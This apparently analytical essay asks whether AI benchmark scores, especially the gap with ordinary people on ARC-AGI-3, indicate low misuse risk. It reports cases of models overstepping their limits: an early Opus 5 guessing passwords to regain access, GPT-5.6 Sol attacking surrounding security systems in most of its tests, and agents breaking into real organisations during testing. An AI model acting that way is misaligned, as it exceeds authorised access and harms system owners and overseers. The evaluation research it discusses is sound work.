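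A gap with ordinary people is much weaker evidence of safety from misuse than a gap with experts would be, because a criminal can make up for it more easily. The ARC tests consist of tasks that ordinary people can do without training, so a criminal probably already has whatever ability the AI lacks on them. In the biology trial, by contrast, many participants needed someone to correct their choice of DNA pieces, and few people could have done that.

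This assumes the person can see where the model is stuck. Someone who knows nothing about networks may not notice that an attack has gone wrong, or may not understand the situation well enough to use common sense.

A person can also help in advance. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of its public games, then tried these harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of a game called tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize reasonably concludes that such harnesses should not be used to measure progress toward AGI, since they work on some games and not on others. But the result on tr87 is a concern for misuse, because once a person had written down a strategy, the model could use it as often as anyone liked. A criminal could likewise write down a strategy once and have a model use it against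 hundreds of similar networks. The result on bp35 suggests that this would be less useful against an unusual target.

If an AI still needs a person's help, that limits how much damage a criminal can do with it. If each attack needs ten minutes of help, one person working eight hours can support 48 attacks a day. If the attacks need no help, the only limit is what the criminal can spend on computing. Closing the gap could therefore make misuse much more common even if it made no single attack more dangerous.

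When a system acts alone, the gap is better evidence of safety, because nobody is there to do the step it is weak at. But such a system may not need much adaptability to cause harm. For example, a model that already has access to a company's code doesn't need to break in. Anthropic worries about misaligned systems (ones that act against their developer's intentions) that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. Its concern requires only that they have "at least moderate capacity" to act independently and hide that they are doing so.

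Anthropic also reports that when someone at its offices accidentally logged an early version of Opus 5 out of a service, the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not consider occasional actions like this, in pursuit of a task, to be a significant risk, but guessing passwords takes far less ability than winning ls20.

### The same models on games, an exam and attacks

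To test the argument, the table compares the exam scores of three models from 2026 with evaluators' findings on their dangerous abilities. The finding for Opus 4.6 comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Institute also tested an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic published its findings in the system card. The finding for Astra comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The exam scores for Opus 5 and Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists each model's best result at any reasoning setting. The range for Opus 4.6 is a rough one from Texas A&M University.

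| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Humanity's Last Exam | Finding about cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | About 40% to 50%, conditions not stated | Completed 16 of 32 steps on average in the Institute's simulated company network |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16%, high reasoning setting only | 63.6%, with tools | Early version took over the same network in 8 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, Standard harness | 57.2%, with tools | OpenAI's first model at its Critical level |

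Opus 4.6 is the clearest counterexample to the argument that a remaining gap with ordinary people means low risk. It scored far below them on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed half the steps of an attack that the Institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. The attacker gains control of the network only in the last steps, so completing half the steps doesn't mean doing half the damage, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, these results would have been a poor reason to stop worrying. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts that spring, only weeks after ARC-AGI-3 came out with a top score below 1%. Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have an official ARC-AGI-3 score, so it can't be added to the table.

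The exam can also be misleading. Astra scored 57.2%, below Opus 5 and further below Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, which scored 65.0%. A government that went by these scores would have worried less about Astra than about either of the other two. Yet OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra attacked a browser with strong protections and found a way to run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file.

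The exam scores need some caution because the models used tools, so the scores partly measure how well a model searches the web. The companies may also have run the exam differently. Anthropic, for example, blocks websites known to discuss the exam's questions and marks an answer wrong if the model appears to have looked it up. The comparison also depends on the exam. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scores 96.0%, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both score 93.7%.

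Agents also broke into real organizations' systems during tests in 2026, so the concern isn't limited to simulated networks.

### Why three models can't settle it

In the table, models with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores also have more serious findings about cyberattacks. With only three models, this is weak evidence that the games predict danger better than the exam does. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six. A correlation across three models would have to be above 0.997 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

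The models also came out in February, July and September of 2026, so almost anything that rose during that year would match the order in the table, including companies' spending on computing. To find out whether game scores predict anything beyond what release dates already do, researchers would need to test many models released at about the same time, some good at the games and some bad, on the same attacks.

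GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, shows how easily one more model could change the picture. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, about a quarter of Opus 5's score. But according to OpenAI, it did better than Opus 5 on three tests of hacking skill:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites) | 78.5% | 70% |
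| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 12.5% |

OpenAI published this comparison and has an interest in the result, but the difference on SRE-Bench is large. The Decoder reports a likely reason for Sol's low score on the games, which is that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI claims that Sol beats Opus 5 when it can keep that reasoning. If OpenAI is right, Sol may be about as good at the games as it is at hacking. But the official score would still have been misleading, because an attacker would let the model keep its reasoning.

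The findings about risk are also on different scales. The Institute counts steps in an attack, while OpenAI assigns a category based on many kinds of evidence. OpenAI placed Sol at High, one level below Critical, but the gap between those levels cannot be converted into a number of steps on the Institute's range.

A company's risk rating also depends on its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it found that one of its safety classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. The models had not become any more capable, so benchmark scores would not have reflected the change in assessed risk.

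In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Three weeks earlier, its system card for Opus 5 had rated this risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A rating that changes this quickly isn't precise enough to test a benchmark against.

### Ability and inclination

Even if researchers tested enough models and found a strong correlation between ARC scores and success in simulated attacks, they still could not use it to predict which models would attack someone without being asked.

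OpenAI built a test of this kind after agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives 48% for Sol. The company ran Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products.

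By the official scores, Sol was much further behind ordinary people than Astra, but only Sol went beyond its task. Someone who relied on the gap would have expected less trouble from Sol. This doesn't mean that better players behave better, because OpenAI had made staying within authorized limits a particular aim of Astra's training, and a different test might rank the two models in the opposite order. A developer can make a model more capable while making its behavior either better or worse.

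### One shared ability or several

The argument from the gap is stronger if a single general ability lies behind success at games, exams and attacks, because a very low score on any of them would then suggest that the model is weak at all of them. Researchers have looked for such an ability by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, on the assumption that one number is enough to describe how capable a model is. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks using this formula:

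$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. The curve has the same shape as the one METR uses for time horizons. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If *α* is 1, a model two units below the benchmark's difficulty would score 12%, and a model two units above it would score 88%. Epoch estimates all the numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

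Like the argument from the gap, this formula treats a low score on ARC as a sign of low general capability. But it measures a benchmark's difficulty entirely by how models do on it, regardless of how easy ordinary people find it. If Opus 4.6 scores 0.50% on the games and gets halfway through a network attack, that suggests the games are harder for models than the attack is, even though people find the attack harder. So even if there is only one general ability, a gap with ordinary people doesn't show that a model is safe. We would need to know how difficult the dangerous task is for models, and the only way to find out is to test them on that task or something close to it.

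One number is probably not enough, either. Epoch has found that scores on benchmarks in different subjects typically have a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for benchmarks in the same subject. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise exactly in step, and 0 that they are unrelated.) A correlation of 0.7 is high, but one score still accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, found a second pattern in the scores and called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. A network attack also requires long tasks with tools, so this pattern may matter as much as the overall score to a government worried about hacking.

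An earlier study, *Safetywashing* by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024), looked at safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. The researchers used a standard statistical method to reduce the scores of dozens of models on general benchmarks to a single capability score, which explained about three quarters of the variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed this score. Hazardous knowledge, as measured by the WMDP questions, followed it very closely, but the calibration error did not.

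This is good evidence that a model's dangerous knowledge grows along with its other knowledge, even when nobody intends it to. But the study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models came out before reasoning models and long-running agents, and its benchmarks were mostly short questions. It can't show whether models that are better at unfamiliar games are also better at attacking networks. The more recent comparison of 54 benchmarks by Shi and colleagues also found a strong shared factor, though in only eight models.

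Anthropic's results for its own models suggest that scores on different tests depend on a shared ability but also on much else. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% to 30.2%, and the share of attempts that produced a complete attack on a version of the Firefox browser rose from 8.8% to 52.4%. The score on CyScenarioBench, a test of longer attacks, rose only from 24.4% to 33.7%. All three went up, as one would expect if the model had become more capable in general.

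But Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model, does not fit this pattern neatly. It attacked Firefox successfully in 88.4% of attempts, far more often than Opus 5, although the AI Security Institute found the two models about equally good at taking over its simulated company network. They were also almost equally good at finding flaws in widely used software, but Opus 5 was weaker at turning a flaw into a working attack. If two models from the same company can be close on some hacking tasks and far apart on others, a puzzle score is unlikely to establish how good a model is at hacking.

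### Matching a model to a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed measuring a model's abilities on 18 scales instead of with a single number. Each scale describes something a question demands, such as a kind of reasoning or knowledge. A language model rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or higher. The researchers measured a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR does with task length.

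This makes it possible to predict a model's results on questions it has not seen. For GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. The researchers also found that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logic also requires specialist knowledge and the ability to monitor one's own reasoning.

The same idea shows why a model can do badly on both kinds of test and still be dangerous. In the table below, the three scales are simplified and all the numbers are invented:

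| | Specialist knowledge | Planning | Learning unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of the hummingbird question | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Demands of a late level of ls20 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Demands of an attack on a weakly defended network | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Abilities of the model | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The model will probably fail the hummingbird question because it doesn't know enough about birds, and it will probably fail the game because it learns new rules slowly. Each test is very demanding on one scale, so it is useful for finding a model's limits. But the model's abilities exceed what the attack demands on every scale.

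Zhou and colleagues used short questions and models that are now several generations old, and nobody has shown that their method can predict success in an attack lasting many hours. A small chance of failure at each step could also add up over such an attack, and comparing ability levels doesn't account for this. But the method addresses the right question about the gap, which is whether the dangerous task requires the ability the model lacks.

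### Attacks that require learning

The argument that a remaining gap with ordinary people means low risk would be strongest for attacks in which conditions keep changing. On the AI Security Institute's original range, the network doesn't change while the model explores it, and many of the network's weaknesses are common ones that a model may have read about. Success there requires only a limited ability to learn something new.

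The Institute has since built a harder range called "Doing Life", with some basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it when the Institute tested Opus 5, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. Getting past basic protections evidently takes few abilities that models lack. None of these ranges has a human defender who notices the intruder, closes off part of the network and sets traps. An attacker facing such a defender would have to keep working out how the situation had changed, which is much closer to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

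The Institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. If models that are poor at the games do much worse there than on the present ranges, while better players do about as well on both, then the gap with ordinary people does provide some protection for organizations that can afford a security team, but little for a small company without one.

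## How far the scores themselves can be trusted

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but experts dispute the answers to more than twice that percentage of its questions. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score changes by 37 points depending on how the test software handles the model's memory. Judging risk from such scores requires knowing how much of a score reflects the test rather than the model.

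### Wrong answers

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used its own search agent and independent specialists to compare the official answers with published research. The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at 29% and adds that FutureHouse has released a smaller set of checked questions.

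The exam's organizers, Phan and colleagues, found fewer errors. They had experts audit two samples of 200 questions each and let the question writers defend their answers. After the first audit, they removed or revised other questions with faults like those it had found, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers. From the second audit, they estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

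In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the organizers found that reviewers disputed about 18% of the answers. The rate rises to 25% if an answer counts as disputed when just one reviewer disagrees, which they say is close to how the outside audit worked. They argue that a single reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases one expert knew something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

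They also point out that some contributors based questions on their own experiments, so a literature search can't always confirm the answer. This is a fair reply to FutureHouse, but if only the person who wrote a question can confirm its answer, nobody else can tell whether a model's different answer is wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. More than 668 of the original answers may have been right, because the researchers also revised unclear questions and were cautious about subjects they couldn't check. After the corrections, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those faulty questions, they made up between 18% and 33% of the exam.

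Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops its own models. They also used models to help find and repair faulty questions, so the corrected answers may lean toward those models tend to give. Specialists made the final decisions, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk.

Errors were even more common in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI originally had mathematicians review a random sample a second time and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

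The first reviewers probably missed so many errors because fully checking a problem can take nearly as long as solving it, which takes hours or days for these problems. By 2026, models could do much of that checking.

### How errors limit the highest score

Suppose that a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong. If a model has accuracy *a* on the sound questions, and a chance *g* of giving the same wrong answer as the key on the others, its expected score is:

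$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,g$$

On questions that require an exact answer, a model will rarely hit on the same mistake as the key, so *g* is close to zero. A model that is always right then scores 1 − *e*:

| Test and source of the estimate | Share of wrong answers | Highest score for a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, organizers' audit | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Its biology, chemistry and health questions, organizers' audit | 18% | 82% |
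| Its text-only chemistry and biology questions, FutureHouse | 29% | 71% |
| FrontierMath before the corrections | 42% | 58% |

These limits may be too low, because a disputed answer can still be right, and some of Epoch's corrections may not have changed an answer.

The difference matters now that models score well. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. If 15.4% of the exam's answers are wrong, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score only about 85%. Fable 5.1 would then have about 20 points left to gain, and would already be answering roughly 77% of the sound questions correctly. If the whole exam were as faulty as FutureHouse found chemistry and biology to be, that figure would be about 92%, and the exam could measure little further improvement. A score well above the limit would be suspicious, because a model could hardly match so many wrong answers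 without having seen them.

Errors in the answer key do less damage to comparisons between models. If they affect two models equally, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 8.5 but doesn't reverse. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch's posts, says the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

Errors in the answer key also inflate the calibration error. A model that knew every answer and always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The calibration errors of 70 to 90 points measured at the exam's launch are far too large for answer-key errors to explain.

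Tests that ordinary people can do have less of this problem, because ordinary people can check them. An ARC-AGI-3 game has no answer key. The program registers when a player has completed a level, and at least two people have finished each game. A programming mistake could still let a player skip the intended puzzle, which is the nearest equivalent to a wrong answer in a key. *ARC-AGI-3* describes using random play of up to a million moves to find such mistakes, and the limit on each level's score reduces the effect of any that remain.

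### Questions that models had already failed

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had failed, so those models were bound to score badly on it. For example, suppose a model always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 300, and gets the other 100 right half of the time. Its accuracy is 65%. If an exam keeps only the questions this model fails on its first try, about 350 remain. On a second try, the model gets about 25 of these right, which is a score of about 7%.

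Suppose a second model also has 65% accuracy but makes different mistakes, and answers 70 of those 350 questions correctly. It scores 20%, which looks like a large advance, although the two models are equally good. The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam included comparisons of this kind. OpenAI's o1 was among the models used to filter the questions, and it scored 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1 was not used for filtering, and it scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Its slightly higher score therefore doesn't show that it had more knowledge.

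Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". They say models scored above zero partly because a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time. They kept such questions instead of filtering again until every model failed everything. This was sensible because more filtering would have made the launch scores even less meaningful. The rise from single digits to about 65% is much too large to come from the choice of questions alone.

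The filter probably increased the share of wrong answers as well. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Ríos traces the high error rate to this rule. About 19% of the attempts to submit a question passed the filter. Suppose 5% of the submitted answers were wrong. Of every 1,000 attempts, 50 would have a wrong answer, and nearly all 50 would be among the 186 or so that passed. More than a quarter of the questions that reached the reviewers would have had a wrong answer. This is only a rough illustration, because many attempts were revisions of the same question, but it shows how a careful group of contributors could produce a key with many mistakes, particularly when the reviews were so short.

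The prizes may have added to the problem by encouraging contributors to write obscure or trick questions. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* raises this possibility but doesn't estimate how many contributors did so.

DeepMind's filter for Humanity's First Exam was much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. It kept a prompt if even one of 20 attempts failed, so a prompt would have a 46% chance of passing the filter even if each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success. Humanity's Last Exam kept a question with an exact answer only if every model failed it. This is partly why the best models initially scored 96% to 98% on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam but in single digits on Humanity's Last Exam.

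The newest models also had an advantage on DeepMind's exam. Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in May and June 2026 using five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among them, so nobody had picked the prompts for its particular weaknesses, which may explain part of its lead over those older models. Kelly and colleagues say that filtering the seeds this way removes tasks that models had already mastered, which makes the exam better at telling models apart.

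### Training to the test

Practising for an intelligence test raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that the same happens to AI benchmarks, because developers choose training data and methods that raise scores. He cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones.

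ARC Prize found a clue that this had happened to its puzzles when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A model receives an ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers from 0 to 9, while people see each number as a colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colours, but the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. A model matching ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

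This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC puzzles, but it isn't evidence that the data included the private ones, because the public puzzles and their colour scheme have been online for years.

*ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a developer could train for the private puzzles without seeing them:

1. A model invents new puzzles that resemble the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers.
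3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and then repeats the process.

Once a model has practised on millions of such puzzles, a private one will probably resemble something it has already seen. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it, but the colour code doesn't prove it. The method is certainly available, since NVIDIA's winning entry in the 2025 competition openly used generated puzzles.

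ARC Prize responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, and it keeps scores from the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves.

Results from the competition support this policy. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one successful entrant found the public games an unreliable guide to the hidden ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a system that averaged 59.4% on the public games in a single run and scored 16.53 on the hidden ones. Some of that difference arises because the hidden games are harder and the levels are weighted differently. But a reader who saw only the public result would think much too highly of the system.

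Astra's score is harder to judge. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models whose training data predate the release of ARC-AGI-3 have scored no more than 30% with the official basic harness. Astra came out more than five months after the ARC-AGI-3 games, so OpenAI had time to train it on similar games, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

The same paper also reports Astra's results on DiG-bench, a test released in August 2026. As in ARC, players aren't told the rules, but the games use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. With a basic harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games. OpenAI would have had little time to train Astra on DiG-bench, which appeared only weeks before the model did. The result suggests that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules outside ARC's games too.

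Expert exams are more exposed in one respect, because the answers to Humanity's Last Exam are public and models could train on them. The organizers added a second private set of questions from late contributions and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. Private questions help outsiders judge the public scores only if someone tests new models on them and publishes the results alongside those scores.

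FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of them. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch could address the suspicion that it did by publishing OpenAI's scores separately for the problems the company can see and those it can't.

### The harness dispute

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model playing the same private games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses at several reasoning settings:

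| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra may have to rediscover that a blue block opens a door if it left this out of its notes. The Provider Adapter preserves its earlier reasoning.

More reasoning helped Astra a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because Astra uses much of its extra reasoning under the Standard harness to work out again what it had already worked out.

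The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns a game when it has to pass on its knowledge in notes. This score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer or an attacker would get.

OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. According to the website Noqta, the company argued that the resulting 7.8% was not a measurement of Sol. Another website, Agentpedia, reports that in OpenAI's own tests on the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with ARC's harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI also estimated from ARC's records that the average human tester would score 48%. The 38.3% can't be compared with the official 7.8%, which comes from the harder private games, but the increase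 from 13.3% shows that memory mattered for Sol too.

ARC Prize originally objected to help made for a particular task. That is a good reason to reject a harness that contains strategies for ARC's games, but a weaker reason to reject the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are useful in any long task. The foundation itself had predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside companies' models, as happened when step-by-step prompting led to o1.

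A harness can do more than preserve memory. In the one Zeng and colleagues built, the model writes a program to predict what each move will do, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan ahead. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. The researchers conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. Someone who thinks a test should measure the model alone could reply that the researchers supplied the scientific method and the model only had to follow it.

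### Seeing or planning

In November 2026, Banwait argued that models do badly on ARC-AGI-3 because they can't see the games properly, and that planning is a secondary problem. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms:

| What the model received | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | Failed after 200 to 300 |
| A picture of the grid | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
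| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline for this level is about 10 moves. If the result is typical, a low score partly reflects the difficulty of reading a picture as a list of numbers, which people don't have to do.

Banwait ran this comparison only once, on a single easy level. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone and succeeded in six moves when he told it what each object was and how the game worked. He takes this as evidence that perception was the problem, but his explanation also meant the model didn't have to discover the rules, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

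His full system gives further reason for doubt. Adding the written description of the scene raised its average on the public games from 59.4% to 63.5%, a small gain for something that is supposed to govern performance. The system scored 16.53 on the hidden games, far above the 1.21 of the competition's first milestone winner, but it also used a different model and a new way of running code, so the improvement can't all come from better perception.

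Zeng and colleagues' results also count against the claim that planning is secondary. They removed parts of their harness one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves. The score was 72.9% with the complete harness, 59.2% without its planning tools, and 52.4% without the step that stops a plan when a prediction fails.

ARC Prize takes the opposite view from Banwait. It argues that perception can't be what limits models, because the hand-made harness that let Opus 4.6 succeed on a variant of tr87 didn't change the screen format. This evidence also comes from a single game. The screen format probably matters a great deal for some models and games, while planning, memory and checking matter for others.

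Expert exams have this problem too. Epoch lets models run code and write up to a million tokens per problem on FrontierMath, and companies often report Humanity's Last Exam scores with web search. But a harness can make much less difference on questions that a model can answer in one reply, as in Humanity's First Exam.

### How long each test lasted

The table below counts a test as nearly saturated when a model reaches 90%. Several dates are the latest possible, because a model may have passed 90% earlier. For FrontierMath, the table uses Tier 4, the hardest part, which Epoch completed on 30 June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The ARC-AGI-1 date comes from ARC Prize's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5%.

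| Test | Launch | Time until a model scored 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert exams** | | |
| MMLU | 2020 | Under 5 years |
| MATH | 2021 | About 3 years |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Under 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not reached by September 2026 (65.0%) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2025 | About 14 months |
| **Tests that ordinary people can do** | | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Under 7 years |
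| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 5 months with the Provider Adapter; not reached by September 2026 with the Standard harness (62.7%) |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | Reached at launch (92.4% on its main score) |

Expert exams and comparisons with ordinary people don't clearly differ in how long they last. The launch year seems to matter more, since tests from 2023 and earlier generally lasted years, while FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 both lasted a little over one year. ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest, but it came out before developers had models that could reason at length.

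Humanity's Last Exam has outlasted the other tests from 2025, probably in part because it covers more than a hundred subjects, so progress in mathematics alone can't raise the score very far. Errors in its answer key also make it look more durable than it is. If 15.4% of the key is wrong, a model that is always right will never reach 90%. FrontierMath Tier 4 had the same flaw. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of its original 50 problems, and before that a model that was always right might have scored only about 62%.

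How fast scores will rise in the last stage is also hard to predict from early scores. Karten notes in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 1.5% on 30 June 2026. Nine weeks later it was 62.7% with the Standard harness.
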